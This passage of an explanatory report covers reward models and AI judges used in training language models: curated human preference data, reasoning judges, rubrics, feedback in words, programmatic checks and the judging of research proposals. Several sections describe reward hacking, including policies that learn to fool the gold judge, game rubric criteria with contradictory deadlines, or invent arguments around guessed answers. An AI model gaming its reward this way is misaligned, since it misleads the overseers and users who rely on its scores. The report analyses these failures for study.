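| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one about 40 times its size, so poor labels had probably held back the earlier models more than limited capacity had. Among models trained on the new data, larger ones still did better, and the choice of pretrained model mattered as much as size.

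The human judgements were essential. The average score reached 83 with human guidance, but stalled at 74 to 75 when the team left people out of the eight rounds and relied on language models and a reward model to filter the data.

What the annotators could look up also mattered. In a separate experiment, the team started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and added labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers. The score rose to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when annotators also saw notes on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol with search and other tools. The full protocol's gain was eight times the gain from labels made with only the conversation and answers, as one would expect if ordinary comparisons miss differences that people can't see. Better-informed labels lift that limit because they change the kind of feedback.

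The new data also helped with ordinary people's preferences, where extra forum votes had not improved the *WorldPM* models' performance. On a test of real users' choices, the Llama-based model scored 77.3, compared with 64.2 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Part of this gain may come from the pool including votes from Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied the test.

The method disadvantages people with unusual tastes. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, so the human-checked set contains little information about questions people disagree on.

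Policies trained against the new reward models also improved. A Llama policy averaged 40.9 on four chat tests when trained against the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, and 34.4 when trained against the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter one. However, AI judges grade those tests, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not plot quality against KL divergence, so the results don't show how far the peak in quality moved.

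### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in a single pass, while a reasoning reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict. It may solve the problem itself, compare its solution with the answer and list the mistakes. Developers can train it by rewarding verdicts that match known labels. They can also give it more computation for a hard case by letting it write a longer analysis or by taking a vote among several analyses.

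The Skywork team compared models on JudgeBench, a test made up of difficult pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. The comparisons include OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort. The last column gives the results of the Llama-based Skywork model, which does not reason.

| Subject | o3-mini, low effort | Medium | High | Skywork, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
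| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics | 83.4% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Coding | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 78.6% |

Extra effort helped most in reasoning and coding, where a judge can work out which answer is right from the question itself, though the perfect coding score is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only 42 pairs. Effort helped much less with knowledge, because thinking longer can't supply a fact the judge never learned. In the help service, a reasoning judge could catch an error in a refund calculation, but it could catch a wrong deadline only if the company gave it the refund rules.

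Voting brought even smaller gains. J1, a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters, matched human preferences 60.3% of the time with one verdict per pair and 60.6% with a majority of 32. If every verdict had an independent 60.3% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 88% of the time. The judge must therefore repeat most of its mistakes each time. Some of these apparent mistakes may be noise in the human labels, which more votes can't remove. On pairs with a correct answer, the gain was larger but still modest, from 59.2% to 61.9%.

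A more accurate judge can also be a worse target for training. In the earlier story-writing experiments, judges that answered directly usually produced better policies than judges that reasoned first. In the experiments with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write text that fooled the gold judge too. Reasoning lifts the limit on a judge that has skipped work it can do, but the policy still has an incentive to exploit the judge.

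### Rubrics and written principles

When a refund specialist compares two answers, the company learns which is better but not why. If the specialist writes down the reasons, an AI judge can apply them to every later answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, for a particular question or type of question. A principle is a more general rule, such as "never promise a refund that the rules do not allow".

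The table scores the three answers from the earlier ensemble example with an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Correct deadline | Invented scheme | Padded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how to start a claim | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions that opened items are excluded | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Describes a refund that the rules do not offer | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
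| Total | | 6 | −4 | 4 |

The padded list had ranked first no matter how the company combined the ensemble's scores. The rubric ranks the correct answer first because it contains knowledge that the customers' ratings lacked. If the company trains on 100,000 refund questions with 16 answers each, this one expert-written rubric produces 6.4 million checks.

The AI judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and a policy can exploit how it decides. For example, an answer that mentions three different deadlines, one of them correct, might earn all four points. The specialist could add a criterion against contradictory deadlines, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

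Rubric-based judges do well on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the standard accuracy test. In the Skywork team's comparison, a 72-billion-parameter rubric-based judge averaged 82.1, while the best earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters averaged 76.5. The judge's lead was much wider on factual accuracy (87.2 against 74.1) and on following precise instructions (54.4 against 41.9). The two were built on different pretrained models, so rubrics may not account for the whole difference. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained only on comparisons, averaged 84.1, which suggests that careful comparisons can convey much of what a rubric does.

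A rubric is most likely to fail among the best answers. Once a policy gets full marks on most questions, the rubric no longer separates good answers from excellent ones, but optimisation depends almost entirely on that distinction. To see why, suppose that answer quality is normally distributed and that one of two judges picks the best of 100 answers. Both judges can tell whether an answer is in the top 10%, but one can rank only the answers in that group and the other can rank only the rest.

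| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the lower 90% perfectly, guesses within the top 10% | 99.5% | 1.76 |
| Guesses within the lower 90%, ranks the top 10% perfectly | 59.5% | 2.51 |

The judge with 99.5% accuracy chooses worse answers because the best of 100 is almost always in the top 10%, where it can only guess. Drawing 10,000 answers wouldn't improve its choice, but would raise the other judge's to 3.85.

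In this calculation, quality levels off instead of falling because the judge's errors among the top answers are random. Errors that favour bad answers would make quality fall. The ByteDance team found such errors in practice, with exploitation of its reward model most common and most severe among the highest-scoring answers. Experts who write rubrics should therefore spend their time on the current policy's best answers and look for what still makes some better than others. The rubric will need new criteria as the policy improves, so the company will have to keep consulting these experts.

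### Feedback in words

A comment such as "the deadline for electronics is 14 days, not 30" contains more information than a low score. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculated how much difference this can make. In one example, a learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps, each chosen from S possibilities. It proposes a complete solution, receives feedback and tries again.

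Difficulty here is measured as roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each could still reveal something new about the reward. The table shows how this length grows and gives an example with five steps and ten possibilities for each. The last column gives the average information in the feedback on a first, random attempt.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows like | Five steps, ten possibilities | Information from the first attempt |
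|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 | 0.0002 bits |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 50 | 0.5 bits |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 5 | 3.7 bits |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 16.6 bits |

A learner learns very little from a pass-or-fail reward, because a random attempt is almost certain to fail and the failure rules out only one of 100,000 possible solutions. If the feedback locates the first mistake, the learner can keep the steps before it and work on one step at a time. The number of attempts needed then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

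Feedback in words therefore avoids the one-bit limit on comparisons that Cao's argument for an error floor relies on. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from words is never harder than learning from rewards if the words distinguish between solutions at least as well as the rewards do. But the learner must interpret the words correctly, and the feedback must not systematically point towards a wrong solution.

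The exponential gain is in speed, so a learner with only a bare reward would in principle eventually find the same solution. But with 20 steps and 20 possibilities for each, it would need up to about 10^26 attempts, so in practice the solution can be too slow to find.

The theory also assumes that someone can find the first mistake. A customer who doesn't know the refund deadline can't correct it, however much space the company provides for comments. The company would also lose most of the benefit if it turned each comment into a score, because a score from one to ten carries at most 3.3 bits and doesn't show which sentence was wrong. The company could instead have a language model correct the mistake and use the original and corrected answers as a comparison. The two answers would differ in little except the mistake, so the reward model would be less likely to learn a false cue.

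The experiments do not test the exponential gain directly. The team had a language model play Battleship and Minesweeper with feedback in words, and compared a new search method with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The new method earned more reward, but no condition gave the model rewards alone, without the words, and the team did not train a policy's parameters.

### Rewards checked by a program

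For some tasks, a program can replace the human judge, such as by testing code or checking every step of a formal proof. Experts write the check once, and the program can then score any number of answers without fatigue or noise, so human labelling no longer limits the supply of feedback. The help service could use a program to look up a customer's order and confirm that the answer gives the right deadline and amount, but a program could not easily tell whether the explanation would make sense to someone who was upset.

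A check may cover only part of what people want. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a check on the final answer doesn't assess how the policy reached it. Suppose a policy reasons correctly on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and guesses on the rest while inventing an argument. If half its guesses are right, it gets 80% of the answers right, and a quarter of the rewards go to invented arguments. A formal proof checker avoids this problem by examining each step, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement captures the question they meant to ask.

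Some research tasks also allow automatic checks. Researchers at Anthropic built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, each to fix one known fault in another model. Each automated researcher reads the literature, proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and uses safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. The team considers this work comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. But a benchmark score is also a proxy reward, and the automated researchers optimise it over many rounds, so someone still has to check that the fixes work outside the benchmark.

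### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are a good test of whether AI judges can take over from people on tasks that are hard to judge, because nobody can write a program to decide which proposals are more promising and experts have little time to read them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and turned the scores into 92 comparisons. The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, while the team estimates that other experienced researchers would agree in 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

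The researchers themselves agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time when two of them scored the same proposals independently. If every pair of proposals has a right answer and researchers make independent mistakes, this means each researcher is right about 62% of the time. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, since all the revised judgements taken together agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion 49% of the time. Agreement was 68% among revised judgements made with strong confidence, which corresponds to each researcher being right 80% of the time. Requiring a clear gap in scores raised agreement to about 80%.

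Careful procedures can therefore get a useful signal from experts, but only on some pairs. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons in the analysis of revised scores for the same prompt were made with strong confidence. A reward model trained on all the researchers' comparisons would be learning mostly from noise, and an AI judge that imitated the researchers perfectly would reproduce that noise.

The best model, Fable 5, did better with more computation and written criteria. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and was only 46% without the researchers' scoring rubric. But the models did not fully follow the rubric, under which judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. In 42% of comparisons between proposals from the same prompt, the models' explanations suggested that this had driven their choice.

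This probably explains much of the gap between the best model and the researchers. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The lowest-scoring model was right in only about 41% of pairs, which could be bad luck with so few pairs. If it isn't, that model tends to prefer the proposals that researchers reject. Its rewards would then be worse than random ones, because they would train a policy to write worse proposals rather than give it nothing consistent to learn.

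A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly short analyses without searching the web. More time might improve the judgements of both. *TASTE* measures agreement with the researchers rather than whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score.

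### Preferences that the judge passes on

Training against an AI judge can pass the judge's own preferences on to the policy. Wang and colleagues describe the target of such training as one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. The Skywork annotators noticed strong biases that differed between language models, so the team combined the votes of several. As with ensembles of reward models, voting removes only the biases that the judges don't share.

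Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, tried to measure the effect of a judge's preferences. An agent built on a DeepSeek model chose among 11 answering strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. A judge compared each answer with a step-by-step one, and each win increased the weight on the chosen strategy, making the agent more likely to use it again. With GPT-4o as the judge, the step-by-step strategy ended up with 48% of the total weight. With the DeepSeek model as its own judge, the weights stayed much more even.

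This is weak evidence. The first experiment lasted only 16 rounds, and the standard of comparison was also one of the 11 options, which Liu acknowledges could favour that option. The result also doesn't fit the published method. A win multiplies an option's weight by 1.08, so 16 wins in a row would raise its share from 9% to only about 26%.

Models that people use also show signs of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

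The help service could test for such preferences by having its specialists compare answers from the optimised and reference policies without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. If, over 1,000 comparisons, the judge preferred the optimised policy's answers 80% of the time and the specialists only 60%, the company would know that the judge had greatly overstated the improvement.
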